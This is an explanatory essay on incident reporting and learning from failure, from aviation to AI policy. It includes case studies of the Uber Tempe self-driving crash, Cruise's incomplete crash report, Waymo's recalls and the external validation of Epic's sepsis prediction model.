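The model has also transferred poorly to at least one other industry. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed reporting in nine American industries and found at least eight voluntary programmes in aviation, for different groups of employees. But when the railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim attribute the aviation system's success partly to its protections for reporters and partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early.

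### Why accidents need a separate investigator

ASRS leaves accidents to the NTSB, which can examine wreckage, recordings and sworn testimony and so does not have to rely on voluntary reports. Because the NTSB has no regulatory power, it can criticise the regulator, as it did over Flight 514, without judging its own rules. The Tacoma Narrows investigators lacked this independence from the approach to bridge design they were judging.

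After an accident, the crew may be dead, and survivors may have strong reasons not to admit a mistake. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* argues that investigators must therefore often reason backwards from incomplete facts to a plausible chain of causes. After an incident, by contrast, the people involved can usually explain what they were thinking. The United crew could say that they had looked at the wrong drawing, whereas the NTSB had to infer much the same thing about Flight 514 from a recording. Accident investigation and incident reporting also check each other, because an investigator can search ASRS for earlier cases of a suspected failure mode, and a crash can show which of thousands of minor complaints deserved more attention.

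### Who learns from failure?

These systems assume that people and organisations will learn from what they hear. Researchers have tested that assumption, with mixed results.

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied organisations that launched rockets into orbit, starting with the first launches in 1957. They used each organisation's past successes and failures to predict how its later launches would go. Experience of failure improved later performance more than experience of success did, and its benefit faded more slowly. Because a lost rocket is hard to overlook and usually leads to an investigation before the next launch, the study is evidence that failure followed by analysis improves later performance.

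Near misses are easier to overlook than accidents. NASA had been running aviation's near-miss reporting system for more than 25 years when, in October 2002, a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis's fuel tank and struck part of a booster. The flight succeeded, and NASA kept launching shuttles. Foam struck Columbia's wing at its launch the following January, and seven astronauts died when the shuttle broke up on its return.

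Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016) found a similar weakness among American airlines in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*. They used data from 1990 to 2007 and compared each airline with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between airlines. Accident rates fell after an airline's own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear sign of serious danger. The United crew's descent could easily have been a near miss of the second kind, since the landing was uneventful and they noticed the error only afterwards.

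Individuals and organisations seem to learn differently. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (2013), Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino followed 71 heart surgeons over ten years and more than 6,500 operations with a new technology. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from colleagues' failures than from colleagues' successes. The researchers attribute this to people tending to blame their own failures on bad luck or a difficult case, and other people's on mistakes. The data came from ordinary hospital work, so differences between patients may explain some of the pattern.

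Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach (2019) removed that problem in the experiments reported in *Not Learning From Failure*. In five studies, 1,674 participants answered questions that had only two possible answers, so being told "wrong" revealed the right answer as fully as being told "right". On a later test, participants still remembered less from the questions they had got wrong, even when the researchers paid them to learn. But they learned equally well from other people's failures and successes. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach conclude that people stop paying attention when they fail because failure hurts their self-esteem.

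Taking a quiz is very different from flying a plane, and nobody in these experiments had to analyse an error. But the results are consistent with the findings on surgeons, and together they suggest why an organisation might handle failures better than its members do. It can make someone investigate a failure that the person responsible would prefer to forget. It can also share the lesson with people whose pride is not at stake, which is roughly what NASA does when it removes the names from a report and publishes it.

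### Do small accidents share causes with large ones?

The best-known argument that they do comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) he wrote that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that reducing the small accidents would reduce the large ones in proportion.

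The hospital figures that Wei and Heim cite follow a similar pattern. In one study, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. But these proportions don't show whether minor and major incidents have the same causes. Small thefts are also more common than bank robberies, but preventing the theft of office stationery does not prevent bank robberies.

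Fred Manuele, a safety engineer and persistent critic of Heinrich, could not find the records behind the ratio and showed that its wording had changed between editions. A later edition applied it to 330 accidents of the same kind involving the same person, which is plausible for tripping on a step but not for falling off a roof.

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 workers, showed the danger of relying on the triangle. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its processes were safe. Preventing slips and cuts does not stop a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid. Federal investigators did find relevant smaller failures, counting eight earlier serious releases from the same vent stack, none of which BP had properly investigated.

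Studies of whole industries have had conflicting results. Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen (1998) found that in Finnish construction, fatal accidents were more common in years with fewer accidents overall. But national totals mix many kinds of accident, and companies may have become more or less willing to report minor ones. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) studied individual sites, using 13 years of data from more than 25,000 American mining establishments. Sites with more low-severity incidents were more likely to have a death later. This partly supports Heinrich, although a badly run mine may simply have more of every kind of accident.

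The United near miss was a good predictor of the crash because both had the same mechanism, involving the same drawing on the same chart. A small accident with an unrelated cause, such as a sprained ankle in the baggage hall, would not have revealed the danger at Round Hill. A count of incidents is therefore a poor guide to larger accidents unless somebody has first sorted the incidents by cause and assessed how bad each one could have been.

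### Accidents that analysis cannot prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that even good analysis would be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because they are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small faults interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see, and tight coupling means that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add parts that can interact. Perrow concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power.

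His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, replied in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001) that ordinary management failures explain the accident. In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the valve in time. Engineers at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn its other customers, but the company never sent the warning. If Hopkins is right, Perrow's best example resembles Flight 514, because a near miss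 had already revealed the supposedly unforeseeable combination of faults.

Other researchers pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where crews run complex, fast-moving operations with very few serious accidents. Scott Sagan tested both views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the evidence to support the more optimistic view, but he found a series of alarming near misses and sided largely with Perrow. The dispute is hard to settle because Perrow never said how often such accidents should happen, so a long safe record does not refute him. His theory does limit what people can learn from near misses, because they reveal only combinations of faults that have already occurred, and a complex system has many others.

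In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel objects to the focus on failure. He argues that if something goes wrong once in 10,000 times, researchers who study only that case ignore the 9,999 in which people made the system work. People constantly adjust to missing information and unclear instructions, and these adjustments usually prevent trouble. Safety managers who don't know about them may ban habits that keep the system safe.

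Two flights on the day of the Dulles crash are good examples for Hollnagel's argument. Besides the pilot who asked about the minimum altitude, another captain, arriving six hours after the accident, asked for his position relative to Round Hill and stayed high until he was past it. Investigators could learn from those flights how a careful crew handles a vague clearance. The surgeons who learned most from their own successes also support Hollnagel's argument.

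But investigators recognised those two flights as important only because a third had crashed. Before that, they looked like ordinary landings, as did United's. The engineer Nancy Leveson, in *Safety III* (2020), objects that Hollnagel caricatures traditional safety work, because engineers have long studied how systems work normally to design hazards out. A success may also owe more to luck than to skill. For example, people who watched the Tacoma Narrows Bridge withstand four months of wind before it collapsed were studying a success.

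### What might transfer to AI

Wei and Heim take Perrow's normal accident theory to imply that complex AI systems will eventually have severe incidents. Perrow would have considered giving up the technology, but they look for ways to learn from such incidents. Their nine industries are nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They concentrate on general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

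Wei and Heim find that a single reporting system seldom works for both learning and punishment. A developer will not voluntarily report its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. They therefore suggest that governments may need separate systems, as aviation has, with compulsory reporting for severe harm and voluntary reporting for near misses and hazards. Laws in the European Union and California already require some AI companies to report serious incidents.

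Compulsory reporting can change behaviour if the rules leave few loopholes. One study found that consumers made about 10% fewer complaints of identity theft where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by about 13%. An AI law with a vague definition of "incident" would encourage similar evasion, and there is no agreed definition yet.

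Pesticides harm farm workers, consumers and wildlife in many places, so the reports come from doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and state governments. General-purpose AI is similar, since a teacher, a bank or a hospital may each see a failure that the developer never hears about. A single reporting channel for company employees would miss most of these failures. But too many channels also cause problems. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap, which makes the data hard to combine.

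They are much less sure about copying ASRS itself. Shrishak, a technology-policy researcher, has argued that AI should adopt aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive approach, because databases built on press reports mostly record harm that has already happened. Wei and Heim see several obstacles. Competition discourages AI developers from sharing, and they have been reluctant to disclose even basic facts about their models. Labour unions help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. The FAA's close relationship with airlines helped its programmes succeed, but a similar relationship in AI could give companies too much influence over their regulator.

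An ASRS analyst can also draw on decades of shared vocabulary and expertise. AI has no agreed way of classifying incidents, investigating them or checking whether a fix worked, so people might learn little even from many honest reports. The review cannot show how much difference better reporting would make. Wei and Heim looked for practices that were common or well regarded in industries that already had strong reporting systems, and they did not compare the costs and benefits with those of other ways to make AI safer.

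## The Uber test car crash in Tempe: investigating a failure with many causes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. No self-driving car had killed a pedestrian before. The NTSB, which had investigated TWA Flight 514, spent 20 months on the case. It had much better evidence than it had for Flight 514, because the car's computers had recorded how the software classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go.

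### The last six seconds

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour under working streetlights.

The software sorted each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other. It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along the lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions.

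| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
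| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the delay ends and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The wrong labels might still have done little harm if the software had kept her previous positions, which showed her moving sideways towards the car's lane, but it discarded them each time it changed her label. Uber had also not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, though its operators regularly encountered people doing so and trained for it with motorised dummies.

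Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, even though braking hard would make the impact slower and less likely to kill.

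Removing the delay alone would have changed little, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. The limit was 5 metres per second cubed, so the car took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking. By a rough calculation, a car that began braking at once would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph under that limit, and at about 23 mph under the limit of 20 that Uber adopted later. Brian Tefft estimated in 2011, for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, that the average pedestrian's risk of death is 10% at 23 mph and 50% at 42 mph.

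The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever the car drove itself, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research centre got broadly similar results on a test track.

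That left the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and up again about 1 second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react in time.

### Behind the operator

The NTSB looked beyond the immediate trigger, the operator's phone use, and asked why so much depended on one person and why nobody had noticed that she was not watching the road.

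Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. In autumn 2017, after fitting a tablet that made recording easier, it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the video unless someone had reported a problem. These checks still caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. It treated them as individual offenders, although 18 cases from so few checks suggested that others were going unnoticed. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

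Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test with a person in the car, so it never reviewed Uber's precautions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California.

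Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. By the rule of three, that many miles without a death would rule out only a rate worse than about one death per 190,000 miles. American traffic has about one death per 90 million miles, so Uber's miles on the route were almost no evidence that its cars were as safe as ordinary drivers.

The NTSB still named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Its contributing factors were Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision and lack of measures against automation complacency, as well as Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Signs prohibited crossing there, but a decorative brick strip on the median looked like a path. The city later replaced it with rocks.

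### The crash as a fault tree

A fault tree begins with an accident and works down through the smaller faults that could produce it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Faults joined by an "and" must all occur to cause the event above them, while any one of the faults joined by an "or" is enough.

In a simple tree for Tempe, the car hits a pedestrian at a dangerous speed if all four of these happen:

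- A pedestrian crosses in front of the car.
- The self-driving software does not avoid her, because it predicts her path wrongly **and** does not brake hard once it detects the emergency.
- The factory braking system does not avoid her, because it is off **or** does not detect her in time.
- The operator does not intervene, because she is looking away **and** nobody warns her.

The tree shows that any one of several protections could have prevented the crash or made it less severe. It also shows what Uber gave up when it switched off the Volvo system and removed the second operator. If engineers know how often each fault occurs, they can multiply the probabilities at each "and" to estimate how often the accident will happen.

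But that multiplication assumes the faults are independent. In Tempe they weren't, since the same management had weakened several protections. A fault tree also contains only the faults its author thought of, and engineers usually look for parts that break. But the Uber car reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and the braking delay worked as Uber had designed it.

### Why better automation can make people watch less

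A person's attention also depends on how reliable the automation is. Here is an invented example. A system makes one error every 1,000 miles, and its operator misses 5% of them:

1/1,000 × 0.05 = 1/20,000

That is one unchecked error per 20,000 miles. Engineers then make the system ten times better, so that it errs once in 10,000 miles. The operator now has less to catch, pays less attention and misses 50%:

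1/10,000 × 0.5 = 1/20,000

The figure is unchanged. Complacency cannot cancel every improvement, because an operator can miss at most 100% of errors. In this example, a more than twentyfold improvement makes the car safer even if the operator falls asleep. The danger is greatest below that level, when the system works well enough to bore the operator but still needs supervision.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested the effect in 1993. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while watching for engine faults that an automatic system missed. They caught about 82% of the missed faults when the system's reliability varied, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. They did much better when watching the engines was their only task. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that experts are also susceptible and that simple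 practice does not fix the problem.

The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that it was handing over control, and she took the wheel within 3 seconds. She could respond quickly to an alarm, but in the emergency the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004, however, that terms like "complacency" often relabel an error without explaining it. The operator's phone was streaming before the car reached a public road, which looks more like deliberate rule-breaking than a gradual loss of attention. The NTSB called her distraction both deliberate and a typical effect of complacency. Either way, Uber had strong reasons not to depend on one unsupervised person to watch the road for hours.

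### Leveson's alternative

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Software, operators, managers and regulators all help keep something within safe limits. This requires an accurate picture of what they control and regular information to keep that picture up to date. An accident can happen when control is inadequate, even if every part works as specified.

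Applied to the NTSB's findings, her approach gives a chain of controllers, each missing something important:

| Controller | What it was supposed to control | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | The car's path | Herzberg's previous positions |
| Operator | The software | An alert when the braking delay began |
| Uber's supervisors | The operators | Regular checks of the video |
| Arizona | Testing on its roads | An application describing Uber's precautions |
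| NHTSA | Vehicle safety | Compulsory safety assessments |

A fault tree might leave out the braking delay because no broken part caused it. An investigator using Leveson's approach would ask whether the delay was safe when the operator did not know it had started. The software engineers relied on the operator to compensate for the delay, while the supervisors had little idea whether operators were watching the road. Neither arrangement looks absurd by itself, but together they left the car without a reliable way to stop.

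Leveson's approach takes more time than drawing a fault tree, and it gives no probability for the accident. It can also identify so many weaknesses that a company does not know which to fix first. Its advantage is that it makes the analyst look for management decisions, which a fault tree can also include, but only if the analyst thinks to add them.

### Hindsight and the prosecution

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", according to *NTSB US oversight of selfdriving vehicles is lacking*. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was later charged with negligent homicide, which ABC15 reports carried at least a year in prison. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*.

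There were grounds to prosecute the operator, who had broken a rule covered in her training, and an attentive operator could probably have prevented the death. But convicting her did not change the conditions in which other operators had also used their phones. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way a human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The operator was easy to blame because she was the last person who could have acted and a camera had filmed her not acting, while no comparable video exists of the decision to remove the second operator.

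Hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an event was more predictable than it was, makes all these judgements harder. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and asked how likely various outcomes had been. People who had been told that an outcome had occurred rated it more likely than others did, and most did not realise that this knowledge had influenced them.

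In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how knowing the outcome affects judgements of negligence. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. Among others, who were told that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent, though both groups had the same information about the risk before the flood.

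Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the Tempe crash had been predictable except for its exact time and place. Such claims are easy to make in hindsight, so this one needs support from what people knew before the crash, and some of the evidence provides it. Uber knew that pedestrians crossed outside crosswalks and that operators used their phones. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving division, emailed executives to warn that the cars were having too many accidents and to recommend a second operator. The technology news site The Information reported on the email that December.

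The decision to switch off Volvo's braking system is easier to defend. Both Uber and Volvo considered that system incompatible with Uber's self-driving system, and the decision looks much worse in hindsight because Volvo's system might have prevented the crash.

### Which lessons Uber and the regulators used

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It changed its radar frequencies so that the Volvo system could stay on, and removed the braking delay. It also changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when reclassifying it and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber restored the second operator, created a safety department and installed cameras that sounded a chime when an operator looked away for several seconds.

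In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. This was an easy test, because the engineers already knew what the software had to detect.

The NTSB's formal recommendations were less successful. *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists two of the six as closed. One asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to tell states about the crash and encourage them to review test plans. The other asked Uber to finish building its safety management system, and the NTSB closed it in 2024, after another developer had bought the division. The NTSB also closes recommendations that recipients reject, so a closed recommendation was not necessarily adopted. The page lists no closing date for the other four. Two of these asked NHTSA to make safety assessments compulsory and to evaluate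 them, and two asked Arizona to review companies' plans before testing.

Pennsylvania did more. Its officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced their 2018 guidance, which asks companies how they will deal with inattentive operators. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had applied by 2019, and all used two operators.

In June 2021, NHTSA instead ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. This gives the regulator information after a crash, whereas the NTSB had wanted a review before testing began. The difference still mattered on 3 September 2026, when Tesla began commercial use of its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit that same day into how Tesla had certified the car.

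### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a taxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

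As in Tempe, the Cruise software lost track of a pedestrian and carried out a routine designed for a different situation. It pulled over, which is sensible after a minor collision but not when someone is under the car. Uber's fix of keeping an object's previous positions might not have helped, because the Cruise software also had to detect that the woman was trapped.

Cruise's employees then gave regulators an incomplete account. They played officials a video of the crash, which connection problems interrupted at some meetings, and did not mention the dragging. A written report to NHTSA also left it out. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. In November 2024, however, Cruise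 admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 fine, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi service the following month.

Cruise was legally required to report the crash, but its first account left out the detail that other developers most needed. Compulsory reporting allowed the authorities to punish the omission, but it could not make that account useful to anyone trying to prevent a similar injury.

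### Waymo's record in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now runs driverless taxis in 15 metropolitan areas. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes causing injury. Waymo chose the comparison, but the differences are so large that its estimate of the human injury rate would have to be more than five times too high for the two injury rates to match. This is good evidence that the cars are safer on average, though an average can hide a recurring failure mode.

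In one example, Waymo's cars would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drive on before the lights went off, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, and The Robot Report notes that five came after Waymo had assured the district that new software would solve the problem. Texas authorities asked the company to suspend service in school districts. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient.

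In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked, because most of the school bus violations had happened after Waymo said that every car had the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A later version of the software may have solved the problem, but Waymo had declared success too early.

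Something similar happened in freeway construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed areas, and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. It resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November three of its cars entered another closed construction zone, and the next day a fourth tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) notes that the November incidents came after corrective action for the May ones.

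Waymo's cars no longer have a human operator who might get bored, but an organisation can also become complacent. Waymo twice relied on a fix that it had not tested well enough against the situations its cars would meet.

Regulators have improved more clearly, at least in California. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after a death, while California banned Waymo's driverless freeway rides six days after the first of two incidents in which nobody was hurt. The ban will stay until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company also stopped freeway rides in every other market where it offered them.

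## The Epic sepsis model: hospitals adopt a tool before independent testing

A hospital warning tool can fail without anyone noticing, because the patients it misses are already ill and their doctors may never learn that the software had rated them safe. Finding such failures requires comparing the tool's scores with the outcomes of thousands of patients. By June 2021, hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the researchers who tested it that year described their work as the model's first independent validation.

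### A warning inside the medical record

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many milder illnesses.

Epic Systems sells the patient-record software used by more than half of American hospitals, and its sepsis model ran in the background of that software. Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights each item in the record and combines them into one score, here from 0 to 100. The software recalculated each patient's score about every 15 minutes and alerted staff when it reached a threshold the hospital had chosen.

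Hospitals had good reason to want a tool like the Epic sepsis model. Aquino quotes a doctor at Saint Louis University Hospital as saying that the simpler alert the hospital had used before "fired all the time."

### The Michigan test

Karandeep Singh chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The health system had a licence for Epic's model, but nobody had independently checked its accuracy, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Singh and his colleagues decided to do an external validation, in which people other than the developer test a model on data from places the developer did not use.

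Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model gave alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

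| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Four common measures of accuracy come straight from this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert: 843/2,552, or 33%.
- Specificity is the share of stays without sepsis that passed without an alert: 29,775/35,903, or 83%.
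- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were correct: 843/6,971, or 12%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of stays without an alert that were free of sepsis: 29,775/31,484, or 95%.

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases while giving alerts in 18% of all stays. Of the stays without an alert, 95% were free of sepsis, compared with 93% of all stays, so staff learned very little from the absence of an alert.

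All four measures depend on the threshold. A fifth, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, while the Michigan researchers measured 0.63.

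An alert helps most when doctors have not yet noticed the problem. Of the 843 sepsis patients the model caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts. About 40% of the sepsis patients it missed, or roughly 680, had not received them in time. The model therefore flagged about 21% of the sepsis patients whom doctors were slow to treat. Since it flagged 18% of all hospital stays, it was hardly better than random selection at finding the patients who most needed an alert.

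### Why it did so badly

One explanation is that Epic trained the model on the wrong target. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh points out that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

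The model's inputs also included antibiotics. If a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered them, the patient's score could rise, and the software might then alert the doctor to a condition they already suspected. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much the model depended on such clues that doctors already suspected sepsis. They measured its accuracy on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

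| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before doctors began tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

The model can look good or useless depending on which of its scores evaluators count. On scores from before doctors had acted, it did slightly worse than chance. Patients' records contain less information at that stage, which would make the task harder for any model. But a warning has to come early to be useful, and in 85% of the sepsis cases doctors had acted before the patient met the formal criteria.

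The model's accuracy also depends on the hospital. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a 2023 study that found the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. When researchers later ran the original model at four health systems, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Some hospitals may therefore have been getting the accuracy Epic advertised, but they could not know that without testing the model themselves. Conditions can also change within a hospital. Sepsis alerts rose at 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, but this cannot explain the Michigan result, because the data ended before the pandemic.

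Epic blamed the researchers' setup of the model. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said they had skipped necessary tuning and chosen a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to check many patients. Yet their threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and it could not have improved the AUROC. Epic also said the model would probably have identified the 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That is a real benefit, though staff would have had to deal with 6,971 alerts to get it.

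Epic's better argument was a study from Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Deaths matter more than AUROC, although other improvements in care could have produced the same association. Singh thought Epic had measured something of little use to hospitals or patients, but he did not accuse it of miscalculating.

### How adoption got ahead of the evidence

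*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* argues that people who buy, regulate or even criticise AI products too often assume that the products work. The paper cites research showing that policymakers tend to define AI by how human-like it is, which can distract them from more practical questions. It also notes that many "intelligent" systems in public agencies are simple rules written by hand. Epic's model was a weighted sum of entries in a medical record. That method is fine, but a hospital should ask how many cases the model misses, as it would with a new blood test.

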